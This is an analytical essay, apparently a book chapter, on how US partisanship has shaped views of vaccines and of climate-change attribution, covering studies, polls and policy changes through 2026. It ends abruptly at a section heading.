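Unlike GM food or nuclear waste, vaccines have clearly divided ordinary American voters by party, though not on every question that specialists ask about them. In 2019, 79% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that children should have to get the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to attend public school. By 2023, Republican support had dropped to 57%, while Democratic support was 85%. In both years, though, 88% of all adults thought the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, which means that many Republicans who turned against the requirement still approved of the vaccine.

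### What specialists separate

| Distinction | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| One vaccine or another | MMR and the COVID-19 vaccines | Each has its own benefits and side effects |
| Ingredient, platform or product | Thimerosal is a preservative, mRNA is a way of making vaccines, and Moderna's vaccine against the lung virus RSV is a product | A fault in one product may have nothing to do with its platform |
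| Protection against infection or against severe disease | A vaccinated person who catches COVID-19 but stays out of hospital | The first can fade while the second lasts |
| A reported event or a caused one | A death the day after an injection | Some people would have died that day anyway |
| The safety of a vaccine or the justice of a mandate | A parent who vaccinates their children but opposes school requirements | Research can measure safety, but it can't settle who should decide |

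Unlike the others, the last distinction separates a scientific question from a political one. Someone can consistently believe that a vaccine is safe and that the state shouldn't require it, so a party gap over mandates isn't evidence that either side has misunderstood the science.

### Two claims about autism

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel and developmental problems, eight of whom had reportedly developed symptoms after the MMR vaccine. Wakefield suspected that measles virus from the vaccine damaged the gut and let harmful substances reach the brain. They wrote that they hadn't proved a link, but he told reporters that he favoured giving the measles, mumps and rubella vaccines separately. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, after Britain's medical regulator found that he had acted dishonestly.

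The other claim began spreading widely in the United States in 1999 and concerned thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that stops germs from growing in multi-dose vials. Officials added up the mercury in the vaccines that babies received and found that the total could exceed one federal guideline for a related form of mercury. As a precaution, they asked manufacturers to remove thimerosal. By 2001, the routine vaccines for young children, except some flu shots, contained no thimerosal or only traces of it.

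MMR never contained thimerosal, because the preservative would have damaged the weakened live viruses in the vaccine. The claims about MMR and thimerosal therefore needed separate tests, and researchers in Denmark carried out both using national health registers. Madsen and colleagues (2002) compared children who had received MMR with children who hadn't, and Hviid and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with children born later. To test thimerosal, Hviid and colleagues (2003) compared children who had received a whooping cough vaccine containing it with children who had received the version without it that Denmark later adopted.

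| Study | Children | Comparison | Relative risk of autism (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen, 2002 | 537,303 | MMR or no MMR | 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) |
| Hviid, 2003 | 467,450 | Same vaccine with or without thimerosal | 0.85 (0.60 to 1.20) |
| Hviid, 2019 | 657,461 | MMR or no MMR | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.02) |

A relative risk of 1 means that autism was equally common in both groups. The two earlier studies couldn't rule out a modest increase, but the 2019 results are consistent with an increase of at most about 2%. The 2019 study also found no added risk among children with an autistic sibling. None of these studies was a randomised trial, and parents who refuse MMR may differ from other parents. The thimerosal comparison largely avoids that problem because every child in it had the vaccine.

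In public, the separate claims about thimerosal and MMR merged. More than 5,000 families sought compensation from the federal vaccine court, and their lawyers first argued that thimerosal weakened children's immune systems and allowed measles virus from MMR to persist. The court rejected this theory in 2009. The theory specified how the two might interact, but the slogan at a 2008 march in Washington, "Green Our Vaccines", was much vaguer and covered mercury, other ingredients and the number of injections. These concerns called for different remedies, since removing thimerosal would not address a danger from measles virus and splitting MMR into three injections would not remove any mercury.

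In November 2025 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) blurred the claims further by changing its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based, because studies had not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. Researchers have studied some infant vaccines less than MMR, so a narrower statement about those vaccines would have been fair. But no study of MMR or thimerosal can rule out a link between autism and vaccines in general.

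At first, the vaccine scare did not divide the parties. In 2009, Pew found that 71% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought childhood vaccination should be compulsory. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was a Democrat when he wrote a widely read 2005 article blaming thimerosal for autism. By 2014, support for compulsory vaccination had risen to 76% among Democrats and fallen to 65% among Republicans, so the parties already differed over mandates before COVID-19.

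### Why HPV and not hepatitis B?

Human papillomavirus (HPV) and hepatitis B are both sexually transmitted viruses that cause cancer, HPV mainly of the cervix and hepatitis B mainly of the liver. American states added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements with little argument. Dozens of state legislatures considered requiring the HPV vaccine after 2006, and nearly all refused. In *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, Kahan and Landrum (2017) ask why, since concerns about sex and parental authority alone should have caused a fight over both vaccines.

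They argue that Merck, the manufacturer of the HPV vaccine Gardasil, made choices that turned the vaccine into a political issue. Merck sought fast-track approval, which at first limited the vaccine to girls and women because cervical cancer was the danger serious enough to justify a faster review. Headlines about promiscuity followed. Merck also funded a campaign for school mandates run by Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing abortion restrictions. It then gave money to the Republican governor of Texas, Rick Perry, who ordered vaccination for schoolgirls. The legislature overturned his order before anyone was vaccinated under it.

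State health boards usually add vaccines to the school list with little publicity, as they did with hepatitis B. The HPV vaccine went to legislatures instead, another of the changes of venue that Baumgartner and Jones describe. According to Kahan and Landrum, groups on the religious right had publicly promised not to oppose the HPV vaccine's approval if no legislature required it. Merck's campaign made it harder for those groups to keep treating the vaccine and the mandate as separate questions.

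The comparison is suggestive, but the two vaccines differ in too many ways to isolate Merck's role. Regulators licensed the first hepatitis B vaccine in 1981, not in the late 1990s as Kahan and Landrum say, and the CDC recommended it for all infants in 1991. Parents deciding whether to vaccinate a newborn against hepatitis B don't have to think about their child's future sex life, and the virus can also pass from mother to baby. The hepatitis B vaccine also met some controversy. France suspended its school vaccination programme in 1998 over fears about multiple sclerosis, and a US House subcommittee held a hearing on the vaccine's safety the following year. Still, more than 90% of American 13- and 14-year-olds had received it while legislators were arguing about HPV.

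### The HPV experiment

In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested whether cultural values shape opinions of the HPV vaccine. They asked 1,538 American adults about its risks and benefits and combined the answers into a score from 1 to 4, where higher scores meant more perceived risk. One group of 254 answered without reading any arguments. Another 252 first read a short argument on each side. The other 1,032 read the same arguments, each below a photograph of a supposed professor and the titles of his books, such as *The War on American Manhood*, which hinted at his values.

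Among people who read no arguments, typical hierarchical individualists scored 0.16 points higher than typical egalitarian communitarians. The gap was 0.57 among people who read arguments for and against vaccination, and 0.83 when each side's argument came from a professor who shared its values. When the professors swapped sides, so that the one with hierarchical and individualist values supported vaccination, the gap was again 0.16.

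The most useful result comes from swapping the arguments between advocates, because the science stayed the same and only the advocate changed. Elite cues explain this result at least as well as cultural cognition does. It also suggests something experts could try, since they can often choose who speaks for them.

The evidence that balanced information itself polarises people is weaker. When Kahan and colleagues tested hierarchy and individualism separately, neither significantly changed the effect of reading the arguments. The change was significant only when they tested both together. Reading the arguments also made people more worried on average, raising the mean score from 2.31 to 2.81, a bigger change than the widening of the gap. In the professor experiment, people's values and the match with the advocates together accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores.

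The measures are also a problem. One question used to detect hierarchical values asked about the traditional family in which "the man works and the woman stays home". Answers to that question would very likely predict views about vaccinating girls against a sexually transmitted virus. The risk score combined questions about whether the vaccine was safe with questions about vaccinating all girls, so it can't show whether people judged the vaccine separately from the policy.

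By 2025, Democratic and Republican parents clearly differed over HPV vaccination. Medical Economics (2025) reported on a KFF and *Washington Post* survey in which 76% of Democrats with children aged nine or older had vaccinated them against HPV or expected to, compared with 51% of Republicans. Some of that gap may have come from COVID-19 rather than the original dispute.

### COVID-19 widens the gap

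The parties differed over COVID-19 vaccines before any existed. In May 2020, 79% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans told Pew they would get one. By September both figures had dropped by 21 points, so the gap was still 14 points. A year later, KFF found that 90% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans had received at least one dose, a gap of 32 points.

The simplest version of the elite-cue explanation, in which voters follow their party's leader, fits poorly with how some Republicans responded to President Trump. His administration had paid to develop the vaccines, and some of his supporters booed him at an Alabama rally in August 2021 when he recommended them. But other Republican politicians and conservative broadcasters were sending the opposite message by then, and Zaller's theory applies to them as well as to presidents.

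Some officials also blurred the difference between protection against infection and protection against severe disease. In July 2021, President Biden said on television that vaccinated people wouldn't catch COVID-19. Within days, the CDC reported an outbreak in Massachusetts in which about three-quarters of the cases were fully vaccinated. Andrews and colleagues (2022) later estimated that, in England, two doses of the Pfizer vaccine cut symptomatic illness from the Omicron variant by 65.5% at first, but by only 8.8% after about six months. The CDC estimated that two doses were 57% effective at preventing hospitalization after six months or more, and that three doses were 90% effective. Critics were right that vaccinated people were catching the virus, but many wrongly concluded that the vaccines didn't work.

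Attitudes to vaccines in general also changed. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who considered it "extremely important" to vaccinate children fell from 52% in 2019 to 26% in 2024, while the share of Democrats fell from 67% to 63%. In 2024, 31% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats thought vaccines were more dangerous than the diseases they prevent. Gallup asked about "vaccines" while Pew asked about MMR, and people seem to be warier of the general word, which they may now associate with COVID-19.

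The fall among Republicans looks like spillover from their views of COVID-19 vaccines. The best evidence comes from *COVID-19 Spillover Effects onto General Vaccine Attitudes* (2024), in which Lunz Trujillo and colleagues surveyed the same Americans repeatedly. People's views of COVID-19 vaccines affected their views of flu shots, vaccines in general and even vaccines that didn't yet exist. People on the right and unvaccinated people became more hostile, while people on the left and vaccinated people became more favourable. These opposite shifts would widen a party gap even if average opinion hardly moved.

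Leuchter and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in flu vaccination, which fell in the states with the lowest COVID-19 vaccination rates and rose in those with the highest. State averages can't show whether the same people refused both vaccines, so this is weaker evidence than the repeated survey.

### Reported deaths and caused deaths

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC runs with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), accepts reports from anyone about anything that happens after a vaccination. This passive surveillance, in which officials wait for people to send reports, is good at detecting unexpected problems. By July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of a bowel blockage in babies after RotaShield, a new rotavirus vaccine. Researchers then compared vaccinated and unvaccinated babies and confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine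 that October.

VAERS reports can't show how many of the same events would have happened anyway. Suppose that 10 million people over 65 receive an injection of plain salt water, and that 4% of people that age die each year. The number who die within a week of the injection is about

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.04 \times \frac{7}{365} \approx 7{,}700$$

All 7,700 reports of deaths after COVID-19 vaccination could be accurate even if the vaccines killed nobody. Very many old people were vaccinated within a few months, some of whom would have died in that time anyway, and the FDA required medical staff to report any death after vaccination, whatever the apparent cause.

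The Vaccine Safety Datalink makes the missing comparison possible. It links the CDC to the electronic records of large health systems, so researchers know how many people had a vaccine and what happened to all of them. Klein and colleagues (2021) used it to study 11.8 million doses of the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines. They compared the rates of 23 serious outcomes in people vaccinated within the past three weeks with the rates in people vaccinated three to six weeks earlier. None crossed the threshold for an alert. Among people aged 12 to 39, though, inflammation of the heart muscle was about ten times as common in the first week after vaccination as in the comparison group, which amounted to roughly six extra cases per million doses.

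Broadcasters mostly used the raw reports. In May 2021 Tucker Carlson told his Fox News audience that 3,362 people had apparently died after COVID-19 vaccination, about 30 a day. The word "after" was accurate, but many viewers would have understood him to mean that the vaccines caused the deaths. In November 2025 the FDA's chief vaccine official, Vinay Prasad, went further, writing in a memo to staff that COVID-19 vaccination had killed at least 10 children. He based this on a review of 96 deaths reported to VAERS. Such a review could support his conclusion, because doctors can sometimes identify the cause of a particular death from an autopsy and medical records. But the memo didn't include the details that outside doctors needed to check it.

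KFF (2026) found that 46% of adults had heard the false claim that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus by May 2026, up from 41% in 2023. Hearing the claim doesn't mean believing it. Few people probably knew the difference between the two systems before 2021, so the public may never have made this distinction, rather than having lost it.

### mRNA becomes a category

Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry instructions that a person's cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus. Whether a vaccine uses mRNA doesn't depend on which disease it targets. Moderna uses mRNA for both its COVID-19 and RSV vaccines, while Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine and GSK's RSV vaccine are made from protein.

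Some Republican state legislators tried to make mRNA vaccines a separate legal category. In 2025 an Idaho bill proposed a ten-year moratorium on "gene therapy" immunisations, although mRNA vaccines don't alter a person's genes. A Minnesota bill labelled mRNA injections weapons of mass destruction. In Montana the House rejected a ban on mRNA vaccines by 66 votes to 34. Republicans held 58 of the 100 seats, so at least 24 of them voted against the ban, even though the idea had attracted party activists.

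In August 2025 Kennedy, by then health secretary, cancelled 22 federal mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. He argued that mRNA vaccines don't protect well against infections of the upper airways such as COVID-19 and flu. He didn't separate the mRNA platform from the vaccines made with it, or distinguish preventing infection from preventing severe disease. Ordinary flu shots, which don't use mRNA, are also poor at preventing infection.

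Judging a whole platform can be reasonable. Products that share a technology may share side effects, as the heart inflammation after both mRNA COVID-19 vaccines suggests, and the government has to choose which technologies to fund. Kennedy's department also said its other mRNA work would continue, so it still made some distinction between uses. But the reason he gave can't justify favouring other injected vaccines that have the same weakness.

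### Rewriting the childhood schedule

On 9 June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the outside experts who advise the CDC (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In September the members he appointed in their place advised against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a decision on hepatitis B vaccination (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). In December they voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B dose at birth for every baby and to leave the choice to parents and doctors when the mother had tested negative.

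The health department went further in January 2026, without consulting the committee. It cut the number of diseases for which it recommended vaccinating all children from 17 to 11. It recommended the other vaccines for high-risk children or for "shared clinical decision-making", in which a family and a doctor decide case by case. It still recommended HPV vaccination for every child, with one dose instead of two or three, but no longer did so for hepatitis B. This reversed the contrast Kahan had drawn between the two vaccines. The reversal supports his view that no hazard is certain to become controversial or certain to avoid controversy, though it also shows that a vaccine handled quietly by administrators can quickly become controversial when the administrators change.

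A federal judge suspended the changes in March. CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026) reports that the ruling restored the earlier schedule and the hepatitis B birth dose. Trump responded with an executive order in May and another later in the year. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* describes the second order, which repeated the cut to 11 diseases and called for separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines. Wakefield had recommended separate vaccines 28 years earlier. None is licensed in the US, and KFF found no evidence for Trump's claim that separate injections are safer. Separate vaccines also don't match the practice of other rich countries, although the order was supposed to align the US with them. Denmark, the administration's model, uses the combined vaccine.

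These changes shorten the list of vaccines recommended for everyone and also change what separates one category of recommendation from another. Doctors already used shared decision-making for vaccines whose benefit varied a lot between patients. Applying it to vaccines previously meant for everyone changes the main question from how much a vaccine helps to who should choose. Groom Law Group's *White House Issues Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) reports that in August the department asked the public to comment on the categories themselves. The CDC's recommendations never forced anyone to vaccinate, since the states decide what schools require. Supporters can fairly say that families deserve a choice, but the administration moved the argument about mandates into medical advice, which made the two harder to separate.

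KFF counts 29 states and Washington, D.C., that have moved away from federal advice on at least one childhood vaccine. Democrats held 24 governorships at the time, so at least five of those states had Republican governors. The federal recommendation process had stopped working by September, according to Stobbe (2026) in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*. The following month, a government lawyer asked an appeals court to let Kennedy rebuild the committee, according to Raymond (2026) in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*.

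Trust in the CDC changed with its leadership. In 2020, 90% of Republicans trusted it for information about the coronavirus. In early 2026, KFF (2026) found that 43% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats trusted it on vaccines. Democratic trust had fallen from 64% the previous September. Much as Zaller would expect, it fell because a politician Democrats distrusted, Kennedy, had taken over the agency, not because they had become more suspicious of vaccines. Republican trust barely changed over the same months, so putting Kennedy in charge had not won it back.

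### What the parties still agree on

Parents continue to distinguish between vaccines. In the KFF and *Washington Post* survey of 2,716 parents, 90% considered MMR important for children in their community and 88% said the same of polio, but only 56% did for flu and 43% for COVID-19 (Patient Care Online, *Most Parents Support Childhood Vaccines but Doubt Flu and COVID-19 Shots*). These figures would be much closer together if COVID-19 had led people to see all vaccines as the same. In October 2026, KFF (2026) again found high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines in both parties.

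Even school requirements still have majority support among Republicans in some polls. Truthout's *Majority of Americans Support Childhood Vaccination Despite RFK Policy Shifts* reports a poll by researchers from Harvard and the de Beaumont Foundation in which 90% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans supported them. The Republican figure is higher than Pew's 57%, but the two polls worded the question differently, so the gap doesn't establish that Republican support has recovered. In YouGov's *30% of Republicans say American children get too many vaccines* (2026), the other 70% of Republicans did not say so.

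Vaccines are not the main concern of Kennedy's own supporters either. When KFF asked people in April 2026 why they supported his MAHA movement, only 4% mentioned vaccines or medical choice. Two-thirds of Republicans and 80% of Democrats trusted doctors to act in the public's interest. More Democrats (52%) than Republicans (30%) said vaccine policy would have a major impact on whether they voted.

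Brenan (2026) reports in *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* that support for childhood vaccination has recently risen slightly, to more than seven in ten Americans, but remains lower than in earlier decades, particularly among Republicans. That majority isn't enough for measles, which is so contagious that health officials aim to vaccinate 95% of children. KFF reports that more than three-quarters of states missed that target for MMR among kindergartners in the 2025–2026 school year.

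## Did climate politics blur what scientists attribute to human activity?

In March 2026, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans said that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). That 54-point gap is nearly twice the partisan gap over requiring measles vaccination for school. But scientists attribute several things to human activity, and the parties disagree much less about some of them than about others.

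### Five questions under one word

Scientists use "attribution" to mean working out what caused a change in the climate and what the change led to. *Big Temps, Big Storms, and Climate Change* (Phillips, 2026), an explainer for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, uses the term for human contributions to climate change and for the resulting impacts. Researchers divide attribution into narrower questions because each needs different evidence.

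| Question | How researchers answer it | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Has the climate warmed? | Decades of temperature records | Why it warmed |
| What caused the warming? | Comparing observations with simulations that include or omit greenhouse gases | Whether warming affected a particular storm |
| How far did warming change one event? | Comparing the event's likelihood or strength with and without warming | How much of the damage would have happened anyway |
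| What damage followed? | Linking the change in the event to deaths or losses | Who is responsible |
| Whose emissions were responsible? | Tracing a company's or country's share of emissions through the earlier steps | Whether they should pay |

Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Scientists have observed the greenhouse pattern, which is good evidence about the cause of global warming but doesn't show what caused a particular town's flood. The town needs better drains whatever caused the rain, while the case for cutting emissions depends on what is causing the warming.

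### How to attribute a single event

To attribute one event, researchers usually compare the present climate with a simulated one that people haven't warmed. Let $P_1$ be the yearly probability of an event at least this extreme in the present climate, and $P_0$ its probability without human influence. The risk ratio and the fraction of attributable risk are

$$RR = \frac{P_1}{P_0} \qquad\qquad FAR = 1 - \frac{P_0}{P_1}$$

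If warming raises the yearly chance of a flood from 1% to 3%, the risk ratio is 3 and the fraction of attributable risk is two-thirds. Over many centuries in the warmer climate, two out of three such floods would be extra, but nobody could identify which ones.

These numbers are much more informative than the usual headline about a "link" to climate change. In January 2025 World Weather Attribution, a group of scientists who analyse disasters within days or weeks, estimated that warming had made the hot, dry and windy conditions behind the Los Angeles fires about 35% more likely. That is a risk ratio of 1.35 and an attributable fraction of 26%, so about three-quarters of the risk of such weather would have existed without warming. The estimate covered only the weather, not what started the fires.

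### The Russian heatwave of 2010

July 2010 was by far the warmest July on record in western Russia. About 55,000 people died, and the year's crop production fell by a quarter. The following year, Randall Dole and colleagues concluded that the heatwave was "mainly natural in origin". Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou then estimated an 80% probability that the record would not have occurred without recent warming, and wrote that their results contradicted Dole's.

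Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012), in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave*, explained how Dole's findings and those of Rahmstorf and Coumou could both be right. They ran a climate model on volunteers' home computers, with 1,600 simulations representing the 1960s and 1,200 representing the 2000s. In the simulations, a July as hot as that of 2010 occurred on average once every 99 years in the 1960s climate and once every 33 years in the 2000s climate, a risk ratio of 3. But the warming between those decades added only about 1°C to a heatwave of that rarity, and July 2010 was more than 5°C above average. Most of the excess heat was therefore natural, as Dole had found, and most of the risk came from the warming trend, as Rahmstorf and Coumou had found.

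One degree in five can triple a risk because extreme heat lies in the thin tail of the temperature curve, where a small shift has a large proportional effect. If July temperatures follow a bell curve and reach 5°C above the old average once in 99 years, shifting the whole curve up by 1°C makes that happen about once in 32 years, very close to what the model produced. With a threshold of 6°C, the same shift would make the event nearly four times as likely, so the answer also depends on how researchers define the event.

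Otto and colleagues called their figures illustrative because they had to correct a model that ran about 3°C too hot. Weather records gave a similar ratio but suggested the heatwave was far rarer, occurring about once in 250 years with the warming trend and once in 1,000 years without it. The study compared two decades rather than worlds with and without human influence. Attributing the increase in risk to greenhouse gases therefore depends on other research into what caused the trend.

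Journalists can explain this distinction without formulas, as the website Carbon Brief did for general readers in *New Russian heatwave study solves climate conundrum* (Payne, 2012).

### Probability or storyline?

Some climate scientists think attribution shouldn't start with probability. In 2015 Kevin Trenberth, John Fasullo and Theodore Shepherd argued that climate models simulate heat and moisture well but are much less reliable on the winds that steer storms. They suggested taking the weather pattern as given and asking how warming changed its effects, which researchers now call the storyline approach. For example, air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so the same storm can drop more rain.

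The examples Trenberth and his colleagues gave included the floods around Boulder, Colorado, in September 2013. A probability study had found no sign that warming made such heavy rain more likely there. They pointed instead to the unusually warm sea off Mexico, which had supplied the storm with moisture.

If $E$ is the flood and $W$ is the weather pattern that produces it, the two approaches fit together like this:

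$$\frac{P_1(E)}{P_0(E)} = \frac{P_1(E \mid W)}{P_0(E \mid W)} \times \frac{P_1(W)}{P_0(W)}$$

A storyline study examines what happens once a weather pattern has formed and leaves out whether the pattern has become more common, an omission that worries critics. Suppose warming makes a flood 1.5 times as likely whenever the pattern forms, but the pattern forms half as often. The overall risk ratio is 0.75, so floods have become rarer, but someone who had heard only the storyline would probably think they had become more common.

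Supporters of the storyline approach reply that the second factor is often so uncertain that it hides a well-understood effect in the first. "We couldn't detect a change" then reaches the public as "climate change had nothing to do with it". The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and the historian Naomi Oreskes argued in 2018 that scientists should choose an approach partly by whether they most want to avoid missing a real effect or overstating one. That seems right, but the choice also depends on who is asking. An insurer setting next year's premiums needs the overall probability, while an engineer replacing a bridge may want to know how much more water the same storm would bring.

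The choice can change a damage estimate by tens of billions of dollars. Hurricane Harvey did about $90 billion of damage when it flooded the Houston area in 2017. David Frame and colleagues multiplied that damage by an attributable fraction of about three-quarters and assigned $67 billion to climate change. Michael Wehner and Christopher Sampson instead estimated how much flooding the rain added by climate change had caused, and arrived at about $13 billion. The larger figure concerns the long-run cost of storms with that much rain, while the smaller one concerns the extra water in this storm. A reporter who calls either figure "the climate cost of Harvey" blurs the same distinction that confused people about Russia.

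### Attribution in court

A plaintiff who sues a company over climate damage has to prove every step from the company's emissions to the harm. In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer who lives below a swollen glacial lake, sued the German energy company RWE. He asked RWE to pay 0.47% of the cost of protecting his town, matching the company's estimated share of the world's historical industrial emissions.

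In May 2025 a court in Hamm, Germany, accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for harm on the other side of the world. It still rejected Lliuya's claim, because the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at only about 1%. The judges treated the risk of damage separately from the question of whose emissions were responsible, and the claim failed on the risk of damage.

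American courts have reached the science less often, because oil companies usually argue first that state courts should not hear such cases. Multnomah County in Oregon sued Exxon Mobil and others in 2023 over the 2021 heatwave, and wants more than $50 billion. World Weather Attribution had found that the heatwave would have been "virtually impossible" without human-caused warming. It also found that warming made the heatwave only about 2°C hotter, though the heat broke Canada's national record by 4.6°C. The Russian case suggests that the county's lawyers will prefer the first finding and the companies' lawyers the second.

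Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin took up the last question in 2025, estimating that Chevron's emissions had caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses from extreme heat. That wide range shows roughly how much uncertainty builds up by the end of the chain.

### What voters distinguish

Pew's figures and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* show that voters have split heavily by party on some of these questions. The 2001 figures on effects also come from Gallup, as quoted in *Climate Change Beliefs*, a study of how disasters change opinion.

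| Belief | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are the main cause, Gallup 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| Humans are the main cause, Gallup 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |
| The effects have already begun, Gallup 2001 | 61% | 48% | 13 |
| The effects have already begun, Gallup 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |
| Humans are the main cause, Pew 2026 | 75% | 21% | 54 |
| The Earth is warming, for human or natural reasons, Pew 2026 | 84% | 58% | 26 |

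The last row adds together the people who blamed human activity and those who blamed natural patterns. By that count, most Republicans accept that the Earth is warming, and the party gap is less than half as wide as the gap over the cause. Of all Republicans, 37% chose natural patterns. If Republicans had blurred whether the Earth is warming with why, those who rejected a human cause would mostly have rejected the warming too.

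This is decent evidence that voters still distinguish between warming and its cause, but I have two reservations. First, Pew listed "natural patterns" as an option, which suggested the distinction to people who might not have thought of it themselves. Second, only 28% of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. Some of the others may believe that warming is happening but harmless, while some may have reacted to the phrase "global warming".

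Republicans with postgraduate degrees were more likely to attribute warming to natural patterns (48%) than those who hadn't gone beyond high school (29%). Educated partisans seem to know their side's position better, as both Kahan and Zaller would expect. That position accepts the finding that the climate is warming but rejects the finding that human activity is the cause, so sorting by party has in a way helped keep the two questions separate.

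Americans also distinguish between kinds of disaster. A survey summarised by Oregon State University found that they are fairly confident in linking wildfires and heat to climate change, but less so for hurricanes, flooding and tornadoes. Scientists are likewise most confident about heat and least confident about tornadoes. However, the National Academies' 2016 review of the field also put wildfires near the bottom, because they depend so much on forest management and on whether people start them.

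The public seems to blur what scientists attribute to human activity most when judging unusual weather in general. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 68% of people who had noticed a warmer winter attributed it to human-caused climate change, as did 45% of those who had noticed a colder one. Some scientists hypothesize that Arctic warming sometimes pushes cold air south, but others dispute this, and warming makes cold winters rarer overall. Many of the 45% probably used "climate change" to mean any strange weather.

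### "Global warming" or "climate change"?

Scientists use "global warming" for the rise in surface temperature and "climate change" for that rise plus changes in rain, ice, seas and winds. In 2002 the Republican strategist Frank Luntz advised his party to say "climate change" because it sounded less frightening. Conservative organisations didn't follow that advice for long. *“Global Warming” or “Climate Change”?* (Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz, 2011) found that 9 of 12 conservative think tanks used "global warming" on more of their web pages than "climate change", while 10 of 14 liberal ones used "climate change" on more.

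They also asked 2,267 Americans whether the phenomenon was real, randomly calling it either "global warming" or "climate change". Among Republicans, 44.0% believed in "global warming" and 60.2% in "climate change". Democrats answered almost the same way for both terms, at 86.9% and 86.4%. Using "climate change" instead of "global warming" therefore narrowed the party gap from 42.9 points to 26.2.

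The effect was no stronger among educated people, as it should have been if Republicans were being careful about technical terms. Schuldt and colleagues suggest instead that a cold day seems to refute "warming" but not "change". Their two questions also described temperatures differently, as "going up" in one and "changing" in the other. When a national survey in 2016 dropped those phrases, the difference among Republicans was 8.9 points, about half as large.

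In some later surveys, the choice between "global warming" and "climate change" no longer affected whether people believed it was happening. Soutter and Mottus (2020), in *"Global warming" versus "Climate change"*, repeated an earlier study's procedure with 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia and found no significant effect of wording, though conservatives still believed less than liberals in all three countries. *Shifting views on "global warming" and "climate change" in the United States* (2020) also found no effect on whether people thought the phenomenon was real. But it found that people attributed "climate change" to natural causes more than they did "global warming", so the wording still affected views on the cause, the question on which the parties are furthest apart.

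Republicans may now respond less favorably to "climate change" than to "global warming". Green Queen's *Climate Crisis?* reports an American survey in which 61% of Republicans supported legislation on "global warming" and 50% supported it on "climate change". The question was about policy, so it doesn't directly reverse the 2011 result. It suggests that a term's effect depends on who has been using it lately, and that experts can't expect a label to stay neutral.

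### Whose cues did Republicans follow?

In 2001 a small majority of Republicans accepted that humans were the main cause of warming, but Republican opinion later shifted. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls, some going back to 1986, with a computer analysis of news coverage. They found that climate scepticism followed cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. They argue that Republicans heard Democrats championing the issue and moved the other way. An experiment with 3,000 people recruited online gave some support to the idea that the cues caused the scepticism.

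This adds to Zaller's model, in which people mostly ignore the other party's messages. If hearing from opponents pushes people away, the parties could have separated even if Republican leaders had said nothing. A Democratic politician who explained a risk distinction correctly could then still make Republicans less likely to accept it. The poll evidence rests only on timing, though, and Democrats may have spoken up more in years when something else was also making Republicans doubtful.

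Doubts about science don't always depend on politicians. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news were more sceptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to what they thought about evolution. Religious people have reasons to doubt evolution that don't come from politicians, whereas few people have a comparable personal reason to doubt that greenhouse gases absorb infrared radiation.

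### When a politician blames a disaster on climate change

In *Extreme weather events and the politics of climate change attribution*, Hai and Perlman (2022) ran an experiment on a representative sample of American adults, telling some of them that an official had linked wildfires to climate change. Republicans then rated the official as less capable of dealing with weather disasters and became less willing to support protection against similar disasters in future.

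The second effect is the worrying one, because some Republicans seem to have judged the protective measures by their view of climate change once the official mentioned the cause. Clearing brush and improving evacuation routes make sense whatever share of the fire risk is due to warming. Judging them this way blurs the question of what caused a hazard with the practical question of what to do about it. This was only one experiment, though, and people who live near a wildfire may respond differently from people who read about one.

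Evidence from real disasters is mixed. *Experiencing Natural Disasters Increases Partisan Disagreement on Climate Change* (2024), a column by economists carried by Naked Capitalism, states its main finding in its title. The economists explain in *Climate Change Beliefs* that disagreement can grow because a single disaster is an ambiguous signal that each side can read in its own way. But the Oregon State survey found that Republicans who had suffered from extreme weather were more likely than other Republicans to link it to climate change. The survey is the weaker evidence because it relied on people's reports of their own experience, and someone who already accepts climate change may be quicker to describe a bad storm as an example of it.

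### The fight over the endangerment finding

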